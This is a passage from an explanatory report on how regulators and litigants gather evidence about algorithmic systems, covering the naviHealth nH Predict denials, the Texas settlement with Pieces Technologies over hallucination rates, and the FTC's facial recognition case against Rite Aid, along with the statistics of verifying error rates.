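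The timing suggests a link between naviHealth's work and the rise in denials, but accounts differ on when that work began. The subcommittee's staff described 2022, when the skilled nursing denial rate reached 12.6%, as the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare. In the lawsuit described below, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) dates the start of naviHealth's work for its plans to July 2019. The two accounts may refer to different work, because naviHealth reviews requests for admission separately from patients' continuing stays.

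The Senate's figures count requests to enter a facility. They do not measure how often insurers stopped paying partway through a stay, which many patients who blame nH Predict say happened to them. UnitedHealth also told the court that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care. If so, something else raised UnitedHealthcare's denial rates at those facilities, which account for about 40% of the increase in its post-acute denials between 2019 and 2022.

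### The records that would separate the explanations

An investigator would need four records for each case:

- the prediction, with its date, the software version and the information a coordinator entered
- the reviewer's decision, with its date and reasons, and whether the reviewer had seen the prediction
- the result of any appeal, and whether the patient's doctor submitted new evidence
- the patient's condition when the reviewer made the decision, as the facility recorded it

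If sicker patients explain a rise in denials, the denial rate should stay flat among patients in the same condition. If the company told its reviewers to be stricter, reviewers should deny more of those patients whatever the software predicted. If the software determines decisions, patients in the same condition should lose coverage sooner when it predicts a shorter stay.

The last comparison could mislead, because the software bases its prediction on the patient's condition. A patient with a shorter prediction may be recovering faster in some way the investigator has not measured. A software update could provide stronger evidence. If a new version shortened predictions for one kind of patient, and their coverage then began to end sooner with no change in their recovery or in company policy, the software would be the likely cause.

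Appeal results are a poor measure of how often an algorithm is wrong. Critics often cite a 90% error rate for nH Predict. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces this figure to a lawsuit, which alleged that patients won about 90% of appeals, though only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 9,980 denials that were not appealed might be mostly right or mostly wrong. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the doctor later sent the right paperwork. In that case the original decision was premature, but not necessarily a software error.

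### What the Lokken lawsuit has obtained

Patients and their families filed that lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians. Potter also cites a naviHealth target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the days predicted. If coordinators had to meet such a target, a physician's signature on each denial would be weak evidence that the physician had decided when the stay should end.

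UnitedHealth denies using the software to decide coverage. According to its February 2026 filing, naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who review each patient individually.

Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal Medicare law barred several of the claims but let the contract claims proceed, because UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. The case is now about whether the company kept that promise, which limits the evidence the plaintiffs can demand. UnitedHealth tried to limit the evidence further by starting with only the named plaintiffs' cases, but the court refused in September 2025 (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

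The most important ruling so far is the March 9 *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment. The company must also hand over its internal AI review board's records on the tool, its projections of how much buying naviHealth would save on post-acute care, and records of how it assessed, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations. It must name the physicians and coordinators involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class, so that the plaintiffs can seek their testimony.

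Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a breach of contract. She also excluded policies for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence against the company's statement that it did not use the tool there. Yet she cited the Senate's finding that UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denial rate had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth. That rate includes both kinds of hospital, so the skilled nursing rate would have been better evidence.

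The order does not require UnitedHealth to produce a file that matches each prediction with the reviewer's decision and the appeal. UnitedHealth had separately offered claims data for the proposed class and a sample of administrative records, and those might supply some of this information. The company had 21 days to comply but later sought more time, and the plaintiffs did not object. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert declarations supporting a class action. In August, the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) described a continuing dispute over the bids that UnitedHealth submits to Medicare, which the plaintiffs want to use to calculate damages.

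### Federal action since the Senate report

In June 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services published two reports on decisions that 19 Medicare Advantage companies made in June 2024. One, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers skilled nursing. According to the summary in ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*, the companies denied 12% of requests, with individual rates from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of those. About 17% of all the denials were therefore reversed, and nobody knows how many of the rest would have been reversed on appeal.

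The other report covered the more expensive facilities. MedCity News (2026) reported that CVS denied 80% of requests for stays in long-term acute care hospitals, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, compared with 42% at the other companies. For inpatient rehabilitation, the rates were 66% at UnitedHealth, 54% at Humana and 51% at CVS, compared with 41% at the others. Comparing insurers in the same month removes the effect of changes over time, but one insurer's patients may still be sicker than another's. The inspector general could not explain why some rates were so much higher.

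Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then wrote to the same three insurers, requesting records and answers by July 28, 2026, according to a press release from Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*. They asked about denials, appeals and reversals at each type of facility since 2023, and about the AI tools each company uses. They also asked how often insurers told nursing facility patients that coverage was ending, how long those patients had stayed, and how many appealed successfully. Those figures would finally describe the decision disputed in the Lokken case, but only as totals. Because the senators sent letters rather than subpoenas, the companies could lawfully decline to answer.

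The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has set rules for these tools without collecting the records needed to enforce them. In February 2024 it told insurers that software may help predict the length of a stay, but that they must base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. Commenters on another rule had asked CMS to make insurers report which software they used in each prior authorization decision and who was involved, but CMS decided that the benefit did not justify the work. In August 2024 it proposed collecting data by type of service, but in their 2026 letters the senators still complained of gaps in reporting. KFF notes in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* that CMS's Innovation Center is testing AI tools for prior authorization of a limited set of services in traditional Medicare.

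## Pieces Technologies: checking a vendor's claimed error rate

Senate staff had no reliable error rate for nH Predict. In contrast, Texas investigated Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' records, over an error rate the company had advertised.

Pieces uses generative AI to draft short accounts of a patient's condition and treatment. Doctors, nurses and case managers read them when they hand over patients or plan discharges. The main danger is a hallucination, a false or misleading statement that the AI generates, such as an allergy the patient doesn't have. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), Pieces claimed on its website that its "critical hallucination rate" was below 0.001% and its "severe hallucination rate" was under 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. Neither the state nor the company has explained publicly whether "critical"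 and "severe" were two categories of error or two names for one.

### The settlement

The state announced a settlement on September 18, 2024. In a press release, the Texas Attorney General (2024) called the metrics "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces their patients' data in real time.

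The state did not publish its own estimate of the error rate or explain how it had decided that the company's was wrong. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, asked the attorney general's office how it had investigated but got no reply. A Pieces spokesperson said the inquiry had involved an interview and "extensive" documentation of the company's system for classifying hallucinations, its metrics, and the evidence and calculations behind them. Neither side mentioned any test of the software by the state, or any comparison of its summaries with patients' charts.

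The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, similar to the agreement Earnest signed in Massachusetts. Under Texas law, a company that signs one does not admit a violation, but if it later breaks the terms, the breach is prima facie evidence of a violation (Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*). The breach is then enough to prove the state's case unless the company rebuts it.

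Pieces paid nothing. If it advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must either define the metric and disclose the calculation, or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. It must tell customers what kinds of data and models it used in training, what its products are for, what limits and risks to patients are known, and what kinds of misuse make errors more likely. It must also answer the state's later requests for information. The terms last five years, though Pieces can ask to end them after one.

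Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its figures and accused the attorney general of misrepresenting the agreement. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reproduced a statement in which the company objected that the agreement never mentioned the safety of its products and dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates. The company added that it had spent several years building its own system for grading the severity of such errors because no industry-wide system existed. The allegation did concern advertising and did not identify an injured patient. But the agreement also requires Pieces to warn customers how its products could lead to harm, as Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported, so it does bear on safety.

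### How many summaries the claim requires

A company that checks some summaries and finds no severe errors has shown that the rate of severe errors is probably below some limit, not that it is zero. The limit depends on how many summaries the company checked.

Suppose the true rate is p and reviewers check n summaries chosen at random. The chance that they find no severe error is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is reached when np = 3:

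p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Summaries checked, with no severe error found | 95% upper bound on the severe error rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors to support a rate below 1 per 100,000. If reviewers had found one such error, it would have needed about 474,000 summaries, and if they had found two, about 630,000.

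Even these numbers are optimistic, because the rule assumes that errors are independent. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had generated more than a million summaries for more than 72,000 hospital patients, or about 14 each. If one summary contains an invented diagnosis, later summaries for the same patient may repeat it. At that ratio, 300,000 summaries would come from fewer than 22,000 patients and would provide less evidence than 300,000 unrelated ones.

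Human review on that scale takes a lot of labor. Clinical Trials Arena reported on a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the AI company Mendel, in which a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-generated summary. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work. A reviewer looking only for severe errors would be faster, but at five minutes per summary the work would still take 25,000 hours.

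Disproving the claim takes far less work than confirming it. If the true rate were 1 per 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 summaries would have a 1% chance of containing a severe error, so finding even one would be strong evidence against the claim. If the true rate were 1 per 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Investigators could check stored summaries against the charts they were based on without access to the model, but they would need clinicians to do the review and a lawful way to handle patients' records.

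The company's own announcements gave investigators another reason to ask for the calculations. In August 2023 Pieces put its severe hallucination rate at "less than 0.1%", which it also wrote as the equivalent proportion, "<.001". Finding no severe hallucinations in 3,000 summaries would have supported that claim. Later that year, when the company had passed two million summaries, Dallas Innovates' *Irving’s Pieces Technologies Launches ‘Sculpted AI’ for Health Systems* reported a rate of "under 0.001%", a hundred times lower. In its own announcement, *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock*, the company called this an "observed" rate.

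The software may have improved a hundredfold, and Pieces had said in August that it was on track for less than one severe error per million summaries. But the same drop would appear if someone had copied ".001" and added a percent sign, and nothing public rules that out. Fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 across two million summaries means fewer than 20 errors, while the August claim allowed for nearly 1,000 in the first million. Either the first million contained far fewer errors than that, or the later rate left out some of the early summaries.

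### What counts as a severe error

A company also chooses which errors to count. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) assessed AI summaries of 100 randomly chosen emergency department visits. It found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4, but only three errors in the whole study scored 4 or more on a seven-point scale of potential harm, where 4 meant a potential for permanent harm. A vendor with these results could truthfully advertise a hallucination rate of 42%, or a rate of 3% or less for hallucinations that might cause permanent harm. Neither figure would count omissions, and 47% of GPT-4's summaries omitted clinically relevant information.

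Other companies define serious errors differently. Abridge, which also sells AI documentation tools, classes an unsupported statement as "major" if most clinicians would expect it to negatively affect care if left uncorrected. A wrong dose that made a patient sick for two days could count as major under that definition without causing permanent harm. Pieces was right that the industry had no common scale. Researchers have since proposed scales, including one in Pimenta (2025), *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, but a hospital comparing two vendors' rates still has to compare their definitions first.

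For the same reason, other tools' results cannot refute the Pieces figure. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that researchers found a 12% hallucination rate in a generative AI tool built into a hospital's record system. That is 12,000 times the rate Pieces advertised, but the study tested a different product and may have counted minor errors that Pieces would have left out.

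The way a company looks for errors can lower the reported rate further. The Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company selected summaries at random and used a second AI system, which it called adversarial, to flag any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then assessed and corrected the errors in the flagged summaries, so the physician never saw errors that the second system missed.

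Suppose a company screens 100,000 summaries this way, and 20 of them contain severe errors. The filter flags 16 of the 20, and physicians confirm and correct all 16. The company could report a rate of 16 per 100,000 if it counted the errors it found, or zero if it counted only known errors that remained after correction. The software's actual rate was 20 per 100,000, and four errors are still in patients' files.

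Correcting a sample of summaries also leaves the errors in the rest. If the company had screened only one summary in ten, staff reading the unscreened summaries would still see severe errors at the original rate of 20 per 100,000. In its August 2023 announcement, Pieces listed "human-in-the-loop supervision" among the methods it used to achieve its low rate, but did not specify whether it counted errors before or after people corrected them.

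A filter is still a sensible tool, and probably the only affordable way to screen 300,000 summaries. Pieces had generated at least that many. But the company would have to know how many errors the filter misses, which it could estimate by planting known errors in 300 summaries. If the filter catches all of them, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 1%, at least for errors like the planted ones. If it catches only 80%, the company has to screen 375,000 summaries rather than 300,000 to support the same claim. Physicians should also read some summaries that the filter passed, in case real errors are harder to spot than planted ones.

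### Asking for the evidence

Texas could investigate the claim without running the software because Pieces had presented its error rate as something it had already measured. A company that has measured an error rate should have records that an investigator can demand: its definition of an error, its instructions for reviewers, how it chose the sample, the software version, how many summaries people read and how many they only filtered, and the number of errors before correction. Pieces was also the right company to ask because it had built the software and made the claim, while a hospital that bought the product might have had only the advertised figure.

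The FTC uses the same approach, strengthened by a rule that advertisers must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A missing test can therefore itself be the violation. In September 2024 the FTC announced a case against DoNotPay, which had sold a chatbot as a "robot lawyer", and alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. To prove this, the FTC needs only the company's admission or the absence of any test in its files. That proof would not establish how often the chatbot gave bad legal advice.

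The FTC did have an independent accuracy measurement in its 2025 case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had relied on a model built to classify academic writing while marketing it for a wider range of text. Independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content, little better than guessing if half the samples are AI-written. The testers had query access, meaning they could run the detector on text, and their result allowed the FTC to argue that the claim was false as well as unsupported. The settlement requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well such a product works, and to keep that evidence.

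If the state cannot test the model and the vendor has too few records, the true error rate remains unknown. Suppose Pieces had given Texas records of 10,000 summaries that physicians had fully checked, with no severe errors. The 95% upper bound on the severe error rate would be 0.03%, which is 30 times the advertised rate of 1 per 100,000. Texas could fairly say that Pieces had not supported its claim, but the true rate might still have been below the advertised rate.

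"Likely inaccurate" is a stronger claim than "unsupported". To justify it, Texas would have needed a reason to think the true rate was higher, such as severe errors in the company's own reviews that the calculation left out, a definition of "severe" that excluded errors most clinicians would include, or a mistake in the arithmetic. An insufficient sample would show only that the rate was unsupported. The state may well have had such a reason, but it gives none in its press release.

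The settlement did not produce a measured rate either. It requires Pieces to define a metric only if the company uses one in its marketing, so Pieces could comply by no longer advertising a number. Rachel Snyder Good, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told *Inside Health Policy* that the case showed the need for "a reliable place" where vendors and buyers could test such tools. Texas has since passed an AI statute that specifies what its attorney general can demand from AI companies.

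Hospitals continued to buy the product. MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Ohio, chose Pieces in April 2025, when the software had already produced more than 6.7 million summaries. That September, Smarter Technologies announced that it had bought Pieces and was using its software in a new note-writing product (Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*). A hospital that keeps the software's original drafts can measure the error rate itself, because it already has the patients' charts and clinicians who can check the drafts against them.

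## Rite Aid and hospitals: deployers that could not explain their vendors' systems

Texas could ask Pieces to justify an error rate because Pieces had built the software and advertised the number. Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, had done neither. It bought facial recognition software from two vendors and used it in hundreds of stores to identify suspected shoplifters, without telling customers. On December 19, 2023, the FTC sued the company in federal court in Pennsylvania and announced a settlement (FTC, 2023).

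The system relied on a watchlist of people who Rite Aid believed had stolen or tried to steal from a store, or whom the police had asked businesses to look out for. Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Cameras photographed customers as they entered or moved through a store. The software compared each face with the watchlist and gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold, employees received an alert on their phones with both photographs and an instruction, but usually not the score. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

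The software's false matches led employees to act against innocent customers. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of one such match. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her to a photograph that staff described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

### What Rite Aid asked its vendors

The FTC did not name the vendors. Bitzionis (2020), summarizing a Reuters investigation, identified them as FaceFirst and, from 2018, DeepCam, a company with links to the Chinese government. Reuters found no evidence that anyone had sent Rite Aid's data to China.

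According to the FTC, Rite Aid never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy. In the contract, the vendor refused to make any promise about the accuracy or reliability of its facial recognition and disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. Some alerts repeated that the "entire risk" lay with the user. Rite Aid tried the system in a few stores first but did not measure how many alerts were false. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

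By the time Rite Aid changed vendors, it knew or should have known that the first system produced many false alerts. It still neither requested nor received test results from the second vendor. The second vendor's alerts to employees included the phrase "PROBABLE match" and advice to use discretion.

Rite Aid did receive one useful warning from its first vendor, which explained that photograph quality was "extremely important" and that a poor photograph was useless for matching. The company wrote quality standards that called for even lighting and a face turned squarely to the camera, but routinely ignored them. One employee told a vendor that most of the watchlist photographs taken by the facial recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many thefts happened at night.

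### False matches in the alert logs

Rite Aid could not give the FTC an error rate, but it did have system logs. The second vendor's software let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match", and the logs linked each alert to a store, a time and a watchlist entry. For December 2019 to July 2020, the FTC reported that:

- Employees marked thousands of alerts as false.
- More than 5,000 alerts occurred over 100 miles from the store that had added the person to the watchlist.
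- More than 2,000 alerts came so soon after an alert for the same person in a distant place that one individual could not plausibly have caused both.
- A photograph added in the Bronx in May 2020 set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles.

The FTC also described a watchlist entry that set off more than 900 alerts in five days at more than 130 stores, a majority of the stores using the system. In several cases, employees asked customers to leave because of these alerts.

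Investigators could do all of this without access to the model, using only the times and locations of the alerts. But distance is an imperfect test. Some people on the watchlist travel, so a few of the 5,000 distant alerts may have been correct. The test also misses an unknown number of false matches in which the software confused a customer with someone from the same neighborhood.

The logs also cannot yield an overall error rate, because employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of the alerts. The 1,000 or so Bronx alerts were nearly 5% of all alerts in that period, which implies a total of roughly 21,000. If employees recorded outcomes for a third of these, or 7,000, and marked 2,800 as false, the overall share of false alerts could be anywhere from about 13% to 80%. The low figure assumes that all 14,000 unrecorded alerts were correct, and the high figure assumes that they were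 all false.

More generally, if *b* is the share of recorded alerts that employees marked as false, the share of all alerts that were false lies between:

b/3 and b/3 + 2/3

The two limits are always 67 percentage points apart, whatever employees wrote on the alerts they did record. Those labels are also doubtful, because Rite Aid had never trained its staff to compare faces. There is even less data for earlier years, because the first vendor's software could not record outcomes and Rite Aid set up no procedure of its own.

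The FTC used the confidence scores to look for bias. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores at stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. The same was true of alerts for watchlist entries with typically feminine names compared with masculine ones. Low-scoring alerts were more often false, so these customers probably faced more mistakes. But the FTC inferred race from neighborhoods and sex from first names, much as lending examiners do, and it did not publish how often alerts at each score were wrong. The comparison therefore supports a claim of unequal risk but does not show how large the difference was.

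Rite Aid's choice of which stores got facial recognition added to the inequality, and investigators could count that part. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not.

### Why nobody could say what had gone wrong

Rite Aid's employees knew the system made mistakes. One executive complained to a vendor that a photograph uploaded earlier that day had caused "dozens of false alerts". An employee in Detroit told Reuters that the software "doesn't pick up Black people well", according to Gizmodo Australia. But the company had never measured the error rate or separated the possible causes, which included bad photographs, the size of the watchlist, the threshold and the vendor's algorithm.

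These causes are hard to tell apart because different ones can produce the same log. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million. A store with 1,000 customers a day that searches a watchlist of 20,000 people makes 20 million comparisons and gets about 20 false alerts a day:

1,000 × 20,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 20

If the store searched only the 200 people added by nearby branches, the same software would produce one false alert every five days. A much worse algorithm, wrong once in 10,000 comparisons, would produce 20 false alerts a day even with the short list. An investigator who sees only the 20 alerts cannot tell whether to blame the vendor's algorithm or Rite Aid's decision to search a national list. Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts in both cases, but the software would also miss more of the people it was looking for.

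Separating the causes would take a counterfactual test, such as rerunning the same faces against a shorter watchlist. The FTC reported no such test and no accuracy data from either vendor, and the complaint does not mention a demand to either of them.

### Rite Aid's response and the order

In a statement on the settlement, Rite Aid said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. It described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had stopped using the technology before the FTC began to investigate. That timing is consistent with the FTC's allegation that Rite Aid stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent. Fortune (2023) likewise attributed the decision to the Reuters investigation, published in July 2020. Rite Aid's description of the system as a pilot is harder to accept, because the program lasted more than seven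 years and, according to the FTC, grew out of an earlier pilot.

The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court tested them. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on March 5, 2024, barred it from using facial recognition in its stores or online for five years. It had 45 days to delete the photographs and videos it had collected through the system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. It also had to tell other companies that had received the material to delete it.

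Deletion protected the people on the watchlist, many of whom did not know they were on it. It also removed the material needed to rerun the old matches and find out how many were wrong.

The order included testing duties, but they applied only if Rite Aid used some other biometric surveillance system or returned to facial recognition after the ban. It would have had to:

- test the system before using it and at least once a year afterwards, in conditions that matched real use
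- measure how often the results were wrong, checking them against outside evidence such as identity documents, and whether the rate differed by race, sex, age or disability
- record, for each result, any decision about whether it was accurate and any action employees took
- remove photographs that had produced two or more inaccurate results
- stop using the system if it lacked reliable scientific evidence that the results were likely to be accurate

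Rite Aid would also have to require its vendors, by contract, to hand over everything it needed for an annual written assessment of the system's risks. The assessment would have to cover earlier accuracy tests, how the vendor had developed the algorithm, where the training data came from, and which groups of people the data represented. Rite Aid would have to keep the supporting material for five years.

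Under these terms, Rite Aid could have answered FTC questions that it was unable to answer during the investigation. The order also lets the agency check compliance through federal discovery procedures, including subpoenas to vendors and other outside companies, without first asking a court.

### The California hospital letters

California's attorney general began with the deployers and, as far as the public knows, has not got further. On August 31, 2022, Rob Bonta wrote to the chief executives of 30 hospitals and health systems about racial bias in the software they had bought. According to the California Hospital Association, he asked for:

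- a list of the commercial tools they used to support clinical decisions, manage patients' care, schedule rooms and handle payments
- what each tool was for, how it informed decisions, and any policies or training that applied to it
- the person responsible for making sure the tools did not have a disparate impact by race or another protected characteristic

Jones Day's *California Attorney General Initiates Novel Investigation Into Potential Health Care Algorithm Bias* (2022) notes that these were requests, not subpoenas or CIDs. Bonta called them a "first step" and set a deadline of October 15. The last question was useful because a hospital can answer it without understanding its software, and an answer of "nobody" would be revealing. But the association's summary mentions no request for test results or vendor contracts.

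In November 2022, KFF Health News' *After Election Win, California’s AG Turns to Investigating Hospital Algorithms* reported that Bonta had offered the hospitals confidentiality and that his office would not name them. No findings appear to have followed. In March 2026, Bonta's office argued in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency* that biased software endangered patients. As evidence, it cited a 2019 study of an algorithm for identifying high-risk patients, not anything it had learned from the 30 hospitals.

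Many of those hospitals probably had little to send. Among 2,425 American hospitals that used predictive models, 61% checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% checked for bias, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a recent article on evaluating medical AI. If the 30 California recipients were typical, about 12 had not checked accuracy on their own patients and 17 had not checked for bias.

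Other surveys give different figures. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on hospital AI, cites one in which 71% of hospitals that had adopted AI assessed accuracy and 57% assessed bias. In another, 47% had made no accuracy assessment and 51% had no procedure for assessing bias. Some of the variation may come from how researchers count. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, for example, counted a hospital only if it said it had evaluated most or all of its predictive AI. All such surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, so the share that actually assess their AI may be lower.

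Local checks matter because a tool can work well on the vendor's test patients and badly on a hospital's own. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of a model sold by the health records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In an outside evaluation, the model scored 0.63 on a common measure of accuracy, far below the advertised performance. The score is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher risk score than one who does not, so a coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. A hospital with only the sales material could honestly have given an investigator the higher figure.

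### From the deployer to the vendor

An investigator who sends the first demand to a deployer like these can still trace the system back to the company that built it. The contract is the natural place to begin, because it identifies the vendor and the product and records what the vendor promised or disclaimed. It may also entitle the deployer to audit reports, which the investigator can try to obtain through the deployer.

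Many such contracts contain confidentiality clauses. These generally do not excuse a company from a subpoena, though the deployer will usually warn the vendor, which may then ask for limits. They are a bigger obstacle to a voluntary request like California's, because a hospital that hands over the terms without being compelled may be in breach of contract. The contract may also be missing. Under an earlier data security order, the FTC demanded Rite Aid's contracts with companies that received customers' personal information. More than 420 companies had received it since 2017. The agency said that Rite Aid failed to produce hundreds of contracts or security assessments.

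The purchase documents come next: the vendor's sales presentations, its answers to the buyer's questions, the results of any trial, and the memo in which a manager approved the deal. They can show what the deployer knew and whether the vendor made claims that an investigator could challenge, as Texas challenged Pieces. The usual obstacle is a lack of written records. Rite Aid often assessed its service providers' data security by telephone or in meetings and left most of its own standard form blank. The investigator can question the people who took part, but they may remember little of a sales call from years before.

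The investigator then needs a record of the software version, the threshold and, at Rite Aid, which part of the watchlist each store searched, with the date of every change. Rite Aid chose its threshold in consultation with its vendors, so either side might have this record, unless the software stores only the current setting. Even with a complete record, the investigator can't interpret a threshold of 85 without knowing how many matches at 85 are wrong, which the vendor may say is a trade secret.

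Logs are the best evidence a deployer is likely to have, and at Rite Aid they were good enough to support a case. But a vendor often keeps them on its own servers and may delete them when the customer leaves. Rite Aid began replacing its first vendor in 2018, at least a year and a half before the FTC started its facial recognition investigation.

After that, investigators can learn more only by sending a separate demand to the vendor, which may have accuracy tests at each threshold, results by race and sex, a version history, and complaints from other customers. A federal agency can send a civil investigative demand to a vendor anywhere in the country. A state attorney general may have to persuade a court that the state has jurisdiction over an out-of-state vendor, or seek enforcement in the vendor's home state. If the engineers and records are abroad, even a federal demand may produce little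 evidence.

Trade-secret claims seldom defeat an agency's demand, but they give the vendor a reason to offer summaries instead of data. The vendor can also argue that the requested material is irrelevant. In the Lokken case, that argument kept the plaintiffs from getting the source code of nH Predict.

The vendor may itself be deploying another company's model. Suppose a hospital buys software that drafts medical notes, and the seller built it on a larger developer's general-purpose language model. The seller has its own instructions to the model and perhaps some tests of the finished product. The developer has the training data and its tests of the model alone. Perhaps neither has tested the product on this hospital's patients, so the investigator could get honest replies from the hospital, the seller and the developer and still have no error rate. The developer may not be able to explain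 the errors either. Bonta's office made that point about AI in general in March 2026, while opposing a federal plan to stop requiring vendors to supply documentation with certified health software.

Rite Aid's vendors could not have supplied the missing error rate by themselves, because the rate in the stores depended on both their software and Rite Aid's photographs. If they had tested the software on clear, well-lit photographs, the results would have been a poor guide to its accuracy on blurry images from a drugstore at night. The rate in the stores might not appear in any document from either company.

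### When ignorance is the violation

An investigator might reasonably skip this chain and argue that a company that lets software decide whom to throw out of a shop has a duty to find out whether the software works. On this view, a company that did not ask has broken that duty, and the investigator need not know anything about the algorithm.

The FTC accused Rite Aid of using the technology without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. It could prove most of that by showing that the company hadn't questioned its vendors, tested the technology's accuracy, or checked that employees had completed their training. Massachusetts used similar reasoning when it treated Earnest's failure to test its lending models as an unfair practice. This approach also gives companies the right incentive, because if ignorance were a defense, they would be legally safer never testing their systems.

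Showing that a company failed to test its system may not be enough to prove an unfair practice. Under the FTC Act, the practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A shop that never tested an accurate system has been careless, but it may have hurt nobody. The FTC needed the logs and customers' complaints to prove that Rite Aid's carelessness had consequences.

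*Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that well-funded health systems evaluate their models far more often than rural hospitals and those serving the poorest patients. Treating every missing test as a breach would therefore be hardest on the hospitals least able to run one, while the vendor that sold them all the same tool would face no demand. It would be fairer to ask small hospitals for inexpensive steps, such as requesting the vendor's results and recording when staff override the software, and to ask the vendor for the rest.

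The argument cannot establish the size of the harm. By July 2020, most entries on Rite Aid's watchlist had no name attached, and employees had recorded asking people to leave thousands of times because of nameless entries. They did not have to check anyone's identity first. Nobody can now tell the shoplifters from the innocent customers, or determine how many people Rite Aid wronged and whom it should compensate.

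It also cannot establish the cause, which determines who else is at risk. If Rite Aid's photographs caused the mistakes, another retailer with better cameras could use the same software and make far fewer. If the algorithm caused them, customers of every other shop that bought it faced the same danger, and a ban on Rite Aid did not protect them.

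## Driver assistance and robotaxis: crash reports and vehicle data

Rite Aid's logs recorded little more than where and when an alert went off, but a car with automated driving software can record its speed, camera images, what the software detected, whether it warned the driver, and when the driver touched the brake. The company that built the software usually holds these records, so investigators seldom have to trace a system from a deployer back to its vendor. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also has a standing order that requires companies to report crashes without being asked.

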